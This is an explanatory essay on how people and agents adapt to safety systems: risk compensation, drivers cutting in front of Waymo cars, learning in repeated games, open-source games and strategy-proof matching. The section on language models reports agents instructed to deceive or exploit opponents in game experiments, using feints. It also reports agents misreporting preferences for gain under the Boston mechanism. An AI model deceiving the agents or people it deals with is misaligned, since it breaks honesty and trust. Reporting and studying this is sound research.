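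The result depends heavily on the estimate of how many deaths would have occurred without the rules. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) pointed to several studies in which belts and federal standards substantially reduced occupant deaths. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some compensation, but a much larger engineering benefit. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no compensation. Published estimates of how much of the safety gain is lost to compensation therefore range from almost none to all of it.

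Drivers would have to change their behaviour a lot to fully cancel out the benefit of a seat belt. Crash tests suggest that a belt cuts the risk of death in a crash by 45 per cent, so belted drivers would need to have 82 per cent more crashes of the same severity to offset it.

Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, still think compensation is important. Crash tests and police accident reports suggest that seat belts prevent 40 to 60 per cent of deaths, but studies of whole US states, which include drivers who never crashed, find reductions of about 10 per cent. They attribute the gap to methods that look only at crashes and ignore changes in behaviour.

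Part of the gap may exist because a belt law gets only some drivers to start wearing belts. If a law raises belt use from 20 to 50 per cent of drivers, a belt that prevents 45 per cent of deaths will cut total deaths by only about 15 per cent, even if nobody drives differently. Maheshri and Winston also point out that belt use rose from 70 to 92 per cent between 2000 and 2023 while deaths fell by only 2 per cent. But Americans drove considerably more in 2023, so deaths per mile fell by more than 2 per cent.

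### Anti-lock brakes

Anti-lock brakes keep the wheels turning during hard braking, so the driver can still steer. An analysis of past German crashes predicted that fitting every car with these brakes would cut severe crashes by 10 to 15 per cent. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* tested the theory of risk homeostasis, under which drivers become less careful until the benefit is gone. Researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers in Munich to cars with or without the new brakes. The two groups had different types of crashes but did not differ in how often they crashed overall.

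Random assignment rules out the possibility that careful people chose the safer cars, but it does not show why the brakes failed to help. TRL, a British transport laboratory, found more accidents among older men and among women who drove cars with anti-lock brakes, and suggested that some people could not use the brakes properly, perhaps because they didn't press the pedal hard enough.

Evidence from ordinary drivers suggests that they do not compensate for anti-lock brakes by driving less cautiously. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, secretly measured the speeds of passing cars in Ohio, in wet and dry weather, and used their number plates to find out which had anti-lock brakes. In NHTSA's work on real roads, drivers with anti-lock brakes did not drive faster, accelerate faster or brake harder than others, contrary to earlier test-track results. However, these drivers were not randomly assigned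 to their cars, so some compensation could have been hidden if more careful drivers tended to buy cars with anti-lock brakes.

Compensation is easier to find where people gain a lot from taking risks. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* reports that safety changes to Formula One cars between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Racing drivers can use any added safety to drive faster and win races. Most commuters have less to gain, but a pedestrian who no longer has to wait for traffic saves time on every trip.

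### The yielding game

Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* summarises an argument by the urban planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball (2018), who described crossing the road as a game of chicken. The pedestrian can cross or wait, and the driver can yield or keep going. Pedestrians usually give way because they can't be sure the driver will.

A small calculation shows what changes when the car always yields. Let b be the benefit of crossing at once, c the harm of being hit, and p the probability that the car doesn't yield. Crossing is worthwhile if (1 − p)b is greater than pc, that is, if

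$$p<\frac{b}{b+c}.$$

If being hit is 10,000 times as bad as waiting, the pedestrian crosses only when p, the chance that the car fails to yield, is below about 1 in 10,000. The pedestrian therefore waits for a human driver who fails to yield once in 1,000 times, but crosses in front of an automated car that fails once in 100,000 times.

People who hear about a safety guarantee can therefore change the behaviour it was proved against. A proof that the car can stop in the worst case still holds, but the car makes less progress. Millard-Ball considers three outcomes: pedestrians take over city centres and cars can barely move, governments respond with fences and fines, or people keep driving themselves because human drivers still get through.

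This argument is theoretical, and p in the formula is what the pedestrian *believes*. Many people are not yet confident that an automated car has seen them.

### Cutting in front of a Waymo

The largest direct comparison on real roads uses recordings from Waymo's cars. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) searched 25,906 nine-second recordings for human drivers who changed lanes just ahead of another vehicle. They found 706 cut-ins in front of the Waymo car and 3,172 in front of human-driven vehicles near it.

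| | In front of a Waymo | In front of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Median gap, similar speeds only | 7.51 m | 9.25 m |
| Gaps below 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps below 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |

The 2-metre difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the two groups overlap considerably. If you picked one cut-in from each group at random, the one in front of the Waymo would be tighter about 57 per cent of the time. The tightest cut-ins, however, were less common in front of the Waymo.

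The 2-metre difference changes how hard the car behind must brake if the car cutting in then brakes at 8 m/s². At the speeds typical of the Waymo cut-ins, and with a half-second reaction time, the car behind must brake at 4.8 m/s² to avoid a crash if the gap was 9.57 metres, and at 5.4 m/s² if it was 7.58 metres. A car can brake at either rate on a dry road. Both gaps are well below the RSS safe distance, which would be about 18 metres with the values from the earlier motorway example.

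Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that some drivers exploit a car that they know will give way, while others have learned that it brakes reliably. They cite the higher speeds as support for exploitation, describing them as higher closing speeds. By their own definition, though, the typical driver entered about 7 km/h faster than the Waymo was going, so the gap was growing, which makes a short gap less worrying.

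There are other reasons for caution, and I would trust the direction of the result more than its exact size. Waymo's cars leave more room ahead than most drivers do, which may create openings that a human would have closed. The human-driven vehicles could be up to 75 metres away, where traffic may have been denser or lighter. The median smallest distance during the lane change is also oddly larger, at 12.1 metres, than the median gap at its start, perhaps because only one of the figures is measured from bumper to bumper.

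### A sticker and a fake sensor

In a Dutch experiment, Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022) removed the difference in driving style by having the same professional drive the other car in every run. For *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, 18 men drove along a quiet road and met a Toyota Prius, which in some runs carried a fake laser sensor and a "Self-driving" sticker. Each participant had three recorded runs with the plain car and six with the disguised one.

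As the Prius approached, participants signalled by hand the last moment they would still pull out in front of it. They accepted significantly shorter gaps when they thought the car was automated. Halfway through the disguised runs, some of them read a note saying that the car drove very safely and could predict what others would do. Their average gap then fell from 8.8 to 7.6 seconds, and the average room they left when pulling back in after overtaking fell from 1.7 seconds before the note to 1.3. A note warning that the car might miss things made no significant difference.

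So what people believe about the car can change their behaviour even if its driving stays the same. That matters for a guarantee, since a news story or an advertisement could change how people behave while the policy stays fixed. But the participants only raised and lowered a hand, which is much safer than pulling out. The runs with notes always came after the runs without them, so some of the change may come from practice. The sample was also small, all male and mostly from technical jobs.

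Soni and colleagues found no difference in how closely people *followed* the car. Earlier work mostly did, although the samples were tiny:

- Rahmati and colleagues (2019) put nine US drivers behind an automated car in a field test, and they followed it more closely than a human-driven one.
- Zhao and colleagues (2020) tested ten drivers in China. Those who believed in the technology followed more closely, sceptics kept further back, and the rest showed no difference.
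- Wen and colleagues (2022) used Waymo's recordings, and found shorter time gaps and less steady driving behind the automated car.

The accounts disagree on whether people drive more smoothly behind an automated car. Soni and colleagues report that the drivers in Rahmati's study did, whereas Alhuraish and colleagues report that their speeds varied more.

Soni and colleagues found that people were less careful only when they were in front of the car. Their explanation is that people expected the car to keep a safe distance there, but had to keep it themselves when they were behind or beside it. This is a problem for the assumption that people will behave reasonably, because they seem to become less careful where they expect the car to keep them safe.

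### People who become more cautious

Adaptation can also go the other way. For *It's just another car driving* (2025), Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues interviewed 52 people in US cities where driverless cars operate. An agency recruited most of them, and nearly all encountered the cars regularly.

| What people described | Number out of 52 |
|---|---|
| Being more cautious or hesitant | 19 |
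| Waiting for the car to pass | 17 |
| Slowing down to keep further away | 15 |
| Speeding up to overtake | 10 |
| Taking advantage (cutting in, slowing it down, stepping out) | 10 |

The same person could describe several of these, and the table mixes what people did with what they saw others do. People may also be reluctant to admit bullying a car, and nobody had to mention every habit, so the counts don't show how common each behavior is. Still, caution came up about twice as often as exploitation. Twenty people were unsure whether the cars detected them, and that uncertainty would make a pedestrian wait in Millard-Ball's game.

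*How do other road users react to self-driving vehicles?*, a fact sheet from the Dutch road-safety institute SWOV, reports that pedestrians and cyclists cross more cautiously in front of automated vehicles. But cyclists who had already encountered a self-driving shuttle liked it more and were less inclined to give way to it. If that is typical, recordings from the first months of a service will show people behaving more cautiously than they will later.

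### Cars that push back

An operator can make exploitation less attractive by having its cars yield less. Hauber, Preis and Engeln made 13 sets of observations in San Francisco and interviewed 28 people for *Calibrating Autonomous Vehicles' Prosociality in Interaction with Human Road Users*. Drivers said they cut in on overly cautious cars. The automated cars were consistently defensive with pedestrians and cyclists but more assertive with other vehicles. The researchers judged three manoeuvres, such as tight passes at bottlenecks, to be safety-critical. These observations can't show whether the operators made their cars more assertive because drivers exploited them.

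Crash records don't settle whether people adapt to automated vehicles either. In a US comparison that SWOV describes, every crash involving a self-driving vehicle was with another vehicle, compared with 68 per cent of crashes involving conventional ones. The researchers thought that other drivers might not know what to expect from self-driving vehicles. The same pattern would appear if self-driving vehicles rarely hit fixed objects such as lampposts, even if other drivers behaved as usual. To detect adaptation, analysts would need crash rates over time for cars whose software stayed the same, but operators update the software often.

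Researchers can keep the software unchanged in laboratory experiments. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) programmed a simulated car to make human drivers slow down, for instance by merging in front of them. They programmed it on the assumption that people would always respond to the same move in the same way. In the first study, 45 people chose online whether to yield or pass, and ten others drove with a steering wheel and pedals. Each person had 36 encounters, 12 each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout.

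At first the car's tactics worked, except that online participants rarely yielded at the roundabout. By the end, online participants passed the car significantly more often, and those at the wheel got significantly further along the road. The online group learned to ignore the car, while the drivers learned to anticipate it and steer around it. The drivers had practised to an expert standard beforehand, so their progress is unlikely to reflect general improvement at the game. But they were playing for points and nobody could get hurt, which probably made them bolder than they would be on a road.

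Sagheb and colleagues then built a car that modelled how people learn from it. Twenty drivers encountered each of three versions 60 times: the original, the original with random noise in its movements, and the new one. Drivers learned to get around the first two. After 30 encounters in each setting, the new version still slowed them down on the highway and crossed ahead of them at the intersection. It also had fewer collisions than the other two at the intersection, though not fewer than the noisy version on the highway.

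Participants found the new car harder to predict, which seems to be part of why it worked. In a related test with 11 people, a drone kept them yielding by varying how close they had to come before it backed off. I doubt this is a good model for public roads. Keeping people uncertain about whether a machine will yield may preserve their caution, but they also need to predict it to stay out of its way.

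### From findings to a limit

The conformal method with a safety margin needs a number, k, for the most that people's behaviour can change per unit of change in the policy. None of these studies provides one. Soni and colleagues changed a label, and Alhuraish and colleagues compared Waymo's cars with human drivers, but neither study varied a driving policy by a known amount and measured the largest resulting change in people's behaviour.

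An average shift is also a poor guide to a change in risk, because the same 2-metre shift in the median gap can make a planner more or less dangerous, depending on the gaps at which it fails. Suppose a planner fails in 10 per cent of ordinary cut-ins. If all those failures involve gaps of 5 to 10 metres, and the failure rate within that range stays the same, the overall rate in front of a Waymo rises to about 16 per cent, because such gaps are more common there. If they all involve gaps below 5 metres, the overall rate falls to about 6 per cent.

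In the simulator, people also adapted quickly, changing their response to an unchanged policy after a dozen encounters in each setting. A regular commuter in San Francisco could have that many in a week or two, although real danger may slow the learning. If people on roads learn at anything like that rate, recalibrating once a year would be far too slow.

I don't think the evidence supports a numerical limit on how people will react, least of all for a claim of one failure in a million. But it does help designers decide where to add safety margin. They should expect people to leave less room in front of the car, and shouldn't count on pedestrians staying as cautious as they are at first.

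## Agents that predict the system in return

A driver who cuts in front of a Waymo, expecting it to brake, has a rough model of the car. Other agents can build much more accurate models. A trading firm may reconstruct a rival's program, and an AI agent that negotiates prices may try to work out what the other side's agent expects it to do. The system's world model then includes an agent that is modeling the system, including the system's forecast of that agent.

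This calculation never ends if carried out literally. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes players who each run the other's program to predict its move. Player 1 simulates player 2, who is simulating player 1, and so on, so neither ever moves.

### Why a known forecast defeats itself

Cutting the simulation short doesn't help in matching pennies. Players A and B each put down a coin. A wins if the coins match, B wins if they differ, and the winner takes a point from the other. Suppose A forecasts that B will play Heads, and therefore plays Heads. If B knows the forecast, B plays Tails. A forecast of Tails fails in the same way, so no definite forecast that B knows can be right.

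A forecast can also be a probability. If A thinks B will play Heads with probability q, A expects 2q − 1 points from Heads and 1 − 2q from Tails. A therefore always plays Heads if q is above one half and always plays Tails if it is below, and B can exploit either choice. A is indifferent only if q = ½. A is then willing to toss a fair coin, and doing so makes B indifferent too. The game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, is for both players to toss fair coins. Both forecasts are then correct, but neither player gains an advantage from them.

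### When players can learn to predict each other

If players start with other beliefs and play many times, they may learn their way to an equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that they do under these conditions:

- Each player knows their own payoffs and sees every past action.
- Each starts with probabilities for the strategies the other might be using, and updates them by Bayes' rule.
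- Each chooses the strategy with the highest expected payoff, counting later rounds for less.
- Each gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategy the other is really using. This is the *grain of truth*.

The players' forecasts of future play then become accurate, and play eventually comes close to an approximate equilibrium of the repeated game. (The theorem also holds under a weaker version of the last condition, in which beliefs give positive probability to every event that the real strategies make possible, including events that depend on the infinite future.)

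The idea of the proof is easiest to see when B's strategy is deterministic. Suppose A initially gives that strategy a probability of one in a million. Whenever B does something that A thought at most 50 per cent likely, Bayes' rule at least doubles the probability of the true strategy. That probability can't exceed 1, so A can be surprised this way at most 19 times. Once both players forecast accurately and each plays the best reply to their forecast, they are close to equilibrium almost by definition.

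The theorem is hard to use in a safety case because it doesn't establish when the surprises will come. B could behave as expected for 1,000 rounds and then produce the nineteenth surprise. The players also learn only what happens under the strategies they are using. A may remain wrong about how B would react to something A never does, so designers can't use the theorem to justify changing the system's policy.

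### Why the grain of truth is hard to supply

*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996) shows that for every forecasting rule there is an opponent it predicts badly. This opponent plays Left when the rule gives Left a probability of one half or less, and Right otherwise, so the forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points in every round.

Players therefore have to leave some strategies out of consideration, and they may leave out the one their opponent will use. Suppose each player in matching pennies believes that the other is tossing a coin with a fixed bias, and learns the bias from past rounds. Each player's best reply is nearly always to choose Heads or Tails with certainty, depending on the record so far. Neither player is tossing a coin, so each has ruled out the strategy the other is using.

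Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, proved that this problem is general. Take the set of strategies that each player considers possible for the other. In many games, no beliefs can satisfy all three of these conditions:

1. **Learnability.** If both players use strategies from these sets, they learn to predict each other.
2. **Diversity.** The sets include simple variants of their members, such as the same strategy with Heads and Tails swapped. For every strategy that randomises, they also include a similar one that doesn't.
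3. **Consistency.** Each player has a best reply, or very nearly one, within the set that the other considers possible.

The proof gives each strategy an "evil twin". If s is a deterministic strategy for A in matching pennies, its evil twin is a strategy for B that computes s's next move and plays the opposite. By diversity, A considers the twin possible. By learnability, A would learn to predict the twin, and would then foresee that sticking to s loses every round, whereas tossing a coin would average zero. So s cannot be A's best strategy. A randomising strategy cannot be best either, because if it were, a similar deterministic strategy would be nearly as good.

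The theorem holds for players of any patience if the highest payoff each can guarantee with a fixed action is less than the lowest payoff the opponent can hold them to. In matching pennies, these payoffs are −1 and 0. If the players are sufficiently impatient, it is enough that neither has an action that is at least as good as every other action whatever the opponent does.

Diversity is a natural assumption for designers. A set is diverse if, for example, it contains every strategy up to some limit of complexity, such as every strategy with a ten-round memory. If a system can learn to predict every opponent within the limit, its own best policy lies beyond the limit, so an opponent designed in the same way will have ruled that policy out.

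Nachbar claims only that cautious beliefs are not enough to ensure that prediction succeeds, not that it must fail. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that players only need to be able to learn *optimal* play. With that weaker requirement, they can learn an equilibrium in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games, where both sides gain by choosing compatible actions. The reply is more useful for two cars trying to pass each other than for a guard and an intruder, whose interests conflict.

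### Games in which somebody must fail

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, reach a stronger conclusion without restricting what players believe or how they learn. They start from a two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium gives every action a positive probability, as in matching pennies. Before play begins, they add a small random amount to each payoff, drawn independently from a continuous distribution. Players know the distribution but see only their own payoffs. The players are perfectly rational and base their forecasts only on past actions.

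If the random amounts are small enough, it is certain for almost all payoffs that at least one player never learns to predict the other. A player learns to predict the other if the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and the true ones shrinks to zero, which allows occasional mistakes. Play also fails to come close to equilibrium.

The argument is simplest for players who care only about the current round:

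1. If both players forecast well, neither can be about to play Heads or Tails for certain, because the other would foresee it and exploit it. At least one of them must be randomising.
2. A rational player randomises only when both actions are worth exactly the same.
3. After any number of rounds there are only finitely many possible records of play, and so finitely many forecasts. For each forecast, the chance that a player's randomly drawn payoffs make the two actions exactly equal is zero.

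Most of the full proof deals with patient players, who might follow predictable patterns to earn later rewards. Foster and Young show that good forecasts would force both players to randomise for many rounds in a row, which again requires a coincidence of probability zero.

The theorem depends largely on the assumption that players maximise their expected payoffs exactly. Suppose A gets 1.02 points for matching Heads, 0.99 for matching Tails and −1 otherwise. A randomises only if the forecast probability that the other player chooses Heads is 1.99/4.01, or about 0.49626. At 0.496 A always plays Tails, and at 0.497 it always plays Heads, though the better choice is worth less than 0.003 points more in either case. Against a fair coin, Heads is worth only 0.015 points more to A than Tails. Two players with payoffs like these who ignored differences of that size could both toss fair coins and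 forecast each other correctly. The theorem therefore rules out a proof that relies on perfect rationality to make agents predictable in such games, but it doesn't show that real agents are unpredictable.

### Reflective oracles

One way to satisfy the grain-of-truth condition is to change what players can compute. In computer science, an *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. A *reflective oracle* answers questions such as "Does this program output Heads with probability above p?", even when the program itself consults the oracle. It answers correctly unless the probability is exactly p, in which case it may answer at random.

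That freedom prevents a contradiction. A program could query the oracle about whether its own output is more likely than not to be Heads, and then do the opposite of the answer. A definite yes or no would be false. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs Heads half the time. The probability of Heads is then exactly one half, so the oracle may answer at random.

Wyeth and colleagues consider all the strategies that a program can compute with random numbers and such an oracle. They prove that this set includes every ordinary computable strategy and a best reply to any reasonable beliefs about the set. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then applies, and in matching pennies impatient players end up choosing heads and tails with nearly equal probability. An earlier version, *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), covers players who don't know which game they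 are playing. These players have to explore more than a Bayesian player would, for example by randomly picking a hypothesis in proportion to its current probability and acting on it for a while.

Nachbar's theorem does not apply to the construction because some of the construction's randomising strategies have no similar deterministic strategy in the set. Foster and Young's theorem does not apply because payoffs cannot vary by arbitrary real numbers, and because the oracle can make two actions have exactly the same value.

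Reflective oracles have two major drawbacks. Some are *limit-computable*, which means that a program can produce a series of guesses that approach the right answer, but nobody can tell how close the latest guess is, and a verifier needs a bound on that error. All players must also use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify, although they suggest that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture.

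### A guarantee that needs no forecast

A worst-case model avoids the regress because it covers whatever B does after predicting the system. In matching pennies, A can toss a fair coin and average zero points even if B knows A's whole strategy, as long as B can't see or predict the toss. Foster and Young use this average in their proof as a minimum that any rational player must expect to earn.

This protection holds only on average. A still loses half the rounds, so it is inadequate if one loss is fatal. A also gives up the chance to exploit B's habits. If B plays Heads 70 per cent of the time, always playing Heads would earn A an average of 0.4 points a round.

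The loss is greater when both sides could gain. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, they get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A player who plans for the worst defects, because defecting guarantees at least 1 point and cooperating could earn 0. Two such players get 1 point each instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating.

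### Reading the other side's code

Players can recover those lost points if they can see each other's programs. In an *open-source game*, each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code and then chooses an action. A *program equilibrium* is a set of programs in which no player could do better by changing only their own program.

A simple example for the prisoner's dilemma is a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both get 3 points. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1. The programs compare texts instead of simulating each other, so they avoid an infinite regress. However, an extra space in one copy makes both defect.

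Theorists have designed more flexible programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate. Two of these programs will cooperate with each other if they search long enough for a proof. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. By this theorem, if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. Let S be "both programs cooperate". If S were provable, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, so S would be true. The system can prove this implication, so it can prove S.

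Programs that can read each other's code can still fail to cooperate, because two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. In matching pennies, publishing a deterministic program lets the opponent predict its move and win. Players also need assurance that the published program is the one that runs, and no method can determine what every possible program will do.

### Language models that read and write strategies

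*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) tested whether language models can play this way. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player who always cooperates. They also scrambled every name in the code to test whether models relied on names that reveal the strategy, such as "Tit for Tat". The table shows accuracy when the models reasoned before they answered.

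| Model | Original code | Names scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 79.7% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3% | 81.7% |
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 84.2% |

Scrambling the names in the code made little difference to the models' scores, so the models seem to follow the code's logic. They did worse on strategies that involve chance. Newer models would probably score higher, but a verifier would not need to rely on their judgement for this task because it could run the programs, as Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did to find the right answers.

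Agents built on the model Kimi K2 then wrote programs to play against each other. After every ten rounds of play, each agent could read its opponent's last program and write a new one. Some agents were told only to maximise their score, some to maximise it without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. The agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game of collecting coins on a grid. The coin game has fewer well-known strategies to copy.

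The agents told to deceive tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to use feints, but they did not score much better than their opponents. The agents told not to deceive relied heavily on countermeasures. These results are mildly encouraging, but every agent used the same model, and a stronger model might do better against a weaker one.

When an AI agent in the world model publishes its program, that program can be better than any forecast of the agent's behavior. A verifier can put the program into the world model and prove what happens when it interacts with the system's policy. The proof no longer applies once the agent rewrites its code, which happened every ten rounds in these experiments. To cover the next program as well, the world model would have to describe the language model that writes it and the instructions that model follows, neither of which appears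 in the code. Designers could instead require notice of every change and use a worst-case model until the verifier has checked the new program.

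## Predicting institutions from their rules and incentives

An institution's written rules are a little like an AI agent's published program, because anyone can read them and a verifier can put them into the world model. But people carry out the rules of a court, bank or regulator, and most rules leave those people some discretion.

### Three models of a bank

Suppose an AI system manages a company's cash, and its safety specification requires that staff always be paid on time. The company sometimes has to borrow the money for wages from its bank. Designers could model the bank using its rules, its incentives or its record.

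If a loan agreement obliges a bank to lend whenever a company's debts are below a stated limit, designers can prove, without a theory of what the bank wants, that a system that keeps debts below that limit will always be able to borrow. However, loan agreements often let a bank refuse after a "material adverse change" in the borrower's business, which the bank has to judge. A sound model must then allow for both lending and refusal whenever the clause might apply, so the proof fails unless the company keeps enough cash to survive a refusal.

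An incentive model treats the bank as a player in a game. If a loan would earn £2,000 and refusing it would drive away a customer worth £10,000, we can prove that the bank will lend, provided those payoffs are right. The bank's discretion is less of a problem for this model than for one based only on rules, because the payoffs predict how the bank will use it. But the decision may belong to a loan officer who gets no reward for a good loan and could lose their job over a bad one, and who may therefore refuse.

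The record might show that the bank agreed to all 60 of the company's past requests. Even if the requests were independent, we could conclude only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the refusal rate is below about 5 per cent. They probably weren't independent, since banks cut lending to many customers at once in a crisis. The record also reflects how past managers used their discretion, and a new manager may use it differently.

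Other institutions complicate prediction in different ways. Court records overrepresent close cases, because people tend to settle disputes that have an obvious winner. A regulator that approved a company's cautious proposals may reject bolder ones. A stock exchange's software follows its rules exactly, but those rules determine only how orders become trades, not whether anyone places an order.

### Rules that make honesty the best choice

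People who design an institution can choose rules that make its participants easier to predict. A procedure is *strategy-proof* if telling the truth is at least as good for each participant as any lie, whatever everyone else does. Let u(r, o) be the value of the outcome to a participant who reports r when the others report o, and let t be the truthful report. Then

$$u(t,o)\ \ge\ u(r,o)\quad\text{for every } r \text{ and } o.$$

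The inequality holds for every o, so nobody has to forecast the other participants, and there is no regress of agents predicting one another. No other incentive argument comes as close to a worst-case guarantee. The argument still depends on u describing what the participant wants, and on the participant realising that telling the truth is best.

*Deferred acceptance*, which many school systems use, is strategy-proof for students. Suppose three schools have one place each. (Z's priorities make no difference here.)

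| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's ranking | X | Y | Z |
| Ben's ranking | X | Y | Z |
| Cal's ranking | Y | X | Z |
| X's priorities | Ben | Cal | Ana |
| Y's priorities | Ana | Cal | Ben |

1. Ana and Ben apply to X, and Cal applies to Y. X provisionally keeps Ben and rejects Ana.
2. Ana applies to Y, which takes her and drops Cal.
3. Cal applies to X, which still prefers Ben, and then gets the place at Z.

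Under an older procedure, the Boston mechanism, each acceptance is final. Y would accept Cal in the first round and Ana would end up at Z, so she would do better to pretend that Y was her favourite.

Under deferred acceptance, Ana gains nothing by misreporting her preferences. *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues, 2024) explains this using a menu, the set of schools that Ana could get. The other students' rankings determine her menu, which here is Y and Z. Her own ranking cannot change it, and a truthful ranking gets her the school she likes best on it.

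A student who reports truthfully is also guaranteed that no school she prefers to her own will admit somebody with lower priority there, even if others misreport. Schools can sometimes gain by misreporting, so a model of a school still needs a forecast of the school's behavior.

### How often people misreport

The US residency match, which assigns new doctors to hospital training posts, uses a modified form of deferred acceptance. The modifications make it only approximately strategy-proof, but in simulations of five years' matches, at most nine students a year out of 20,000 or more could have gained by misreporting. Rees-Jones (2016), in *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, surveyed 579 participants in the 2012 match after they submitted their rankings and before they knew the results. Seventeen per cent said their ranking was not their true order of preference. Most of them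 gave reasons such as family or location, which may be part of what they wanted, and only 5 per cent said they had ranked strategically.

Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018), in *An Experimental Investigation of Preference Misrepresentation in the Residency Match*, used gift cards to give participants known preferences, because a survey cannot verify true ones. Just after submitting their rankings for the 2017 match, 1,714 medical students ranked five imaginary residency programmes, worth between $7.50 and $50 in gift cards, under the same matching procedure. The best strategy was to rank the programmes by value, but 23.3 per cent of the students did not. These students earned 21 per cent less than the others, partly because misreporting was more common among students to whom the researchers had randomly assigned low test scores. Distrust of the organisers explains little of the misreporting,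 since 97 per cent of participants trusted them to run the real match honestly.

*"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, by Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, reports a similar rate in a real match, where applicants' careers were at stake rather than a gift card. Israeli graduate programmes in psychology let applicants rank places with and without a scholarship separately. The scholarships were prestigious, came with no obligations and in some cases paid more than $20,000 a year. The organisers told applicants repeatedly that false rankings could only hurt them. Of the 704 rankings in 2014 and 2015 that included an unfunded place where a funded one was also available, 137 (19.5 per cent) still put the funded place lower or left it out.

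The true rate may be higher, because an applicant who ranked a favourite programme too low left no evidence of it. The harm was probably smaller than one would expect from the rate, because only 60 people received funded places through the match in those two years, and weaker applicants misreported more often.

Misreporting preferences does not always change the outcome. In *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (Freer, Klein and Ortega, 2026), 324 parents ranked schools under one of three procedures and earned £55 if they got their top choice. Only 26 per cent of those using deferred acceptance ranked truthfully, not significantly different from the 29 and 23 per cent under the other two procedures, where misreporting can help. But under deferred acceptance, misreporting never got anyone a better place and rarely changed their place at all. A proof that assumed truthful parents would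 therefore have reached a roughly correct conclusion despite its false premise.

People can learn to carry out deferred acceptance without understanding that it is strategy-proof, meaning that they cannot gain by misreporting their preferences. Gonczarowski and colleagues taught the procedure to some of their 542 participants, and about three-quarters of those taught completed the final exercise correctly at the first attempt. The participants taught this way scored 56 per cent on a test of whether they understood strategy-proofness, compared with 54 per cent for people who had learned almost nothing about the procedure. A short explanation using the menu raised the score to 71 per cent. It had less effect on behaviour, with 59 per cent of rankings truthful, compared with 48 per cent without any explanation.

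AI agents may fit the theory better than people do. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash the instructions from an earlier human experiment. Under deferred acceptance, the agents ranked truthfully 95 per cent of the time, compared with about 55 per cent for people. Under the Boston mechanism, they often misreported and got better places by doing so. But they were not consistently truthful under strategy-proof rules, as Gemini's truth-telling rate in another such procedure was mostly only 70 to 90 per cent.

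### Making the best choice obvious

In a *second-price auction*, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Someone who values the item at $10 should bid $10. This is hard to see because a bid of $11 might win the item for $6, and a bid of $10 might lose. The bidder has to compare the two bids case by case to see that whenever $11 would win at $6, $10 would too.

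In a *clock auction*, the price rises until only one bidder is left. Suppose a bidder values the item at $10. While the price is below $10, quitting earns nothing and staying in until $10 cannot lose money, so the bidder doesn't need to consider each case of what the others might do. *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) formalizes this property. A strategy is *obviously dominant* if, compared with any alternative, its worst possible outcome from the point where the two first differ is at least as good as the alternative's best. A procedure is *obviously strategy-proof* if every participant has such a strategy.

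Li tested the idea on 144 students in groups of four. In the first five rounds, the second-highest bid differed from the second-highest true value by an average of $8.04 in sealed-bid auctions and $3.19 in clock auctions. In the next five rounds, the averages fell to $4.99 and $1.77. The same students also shared out four cash prizes in a fixed order of priority, either by submitting rankings in advance or by picking in turn. When they submitted rankings, 36 per cent of games ended differently than they would have if everyone had played the best strategy, compared with 7 per cent when they picked in turn.

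A second experiment gave 404 people a single round with prizes twelve times larger. The failure rates were 40 and 8 per cent, so higher stakes did not noticeably reduce people's mistakes.

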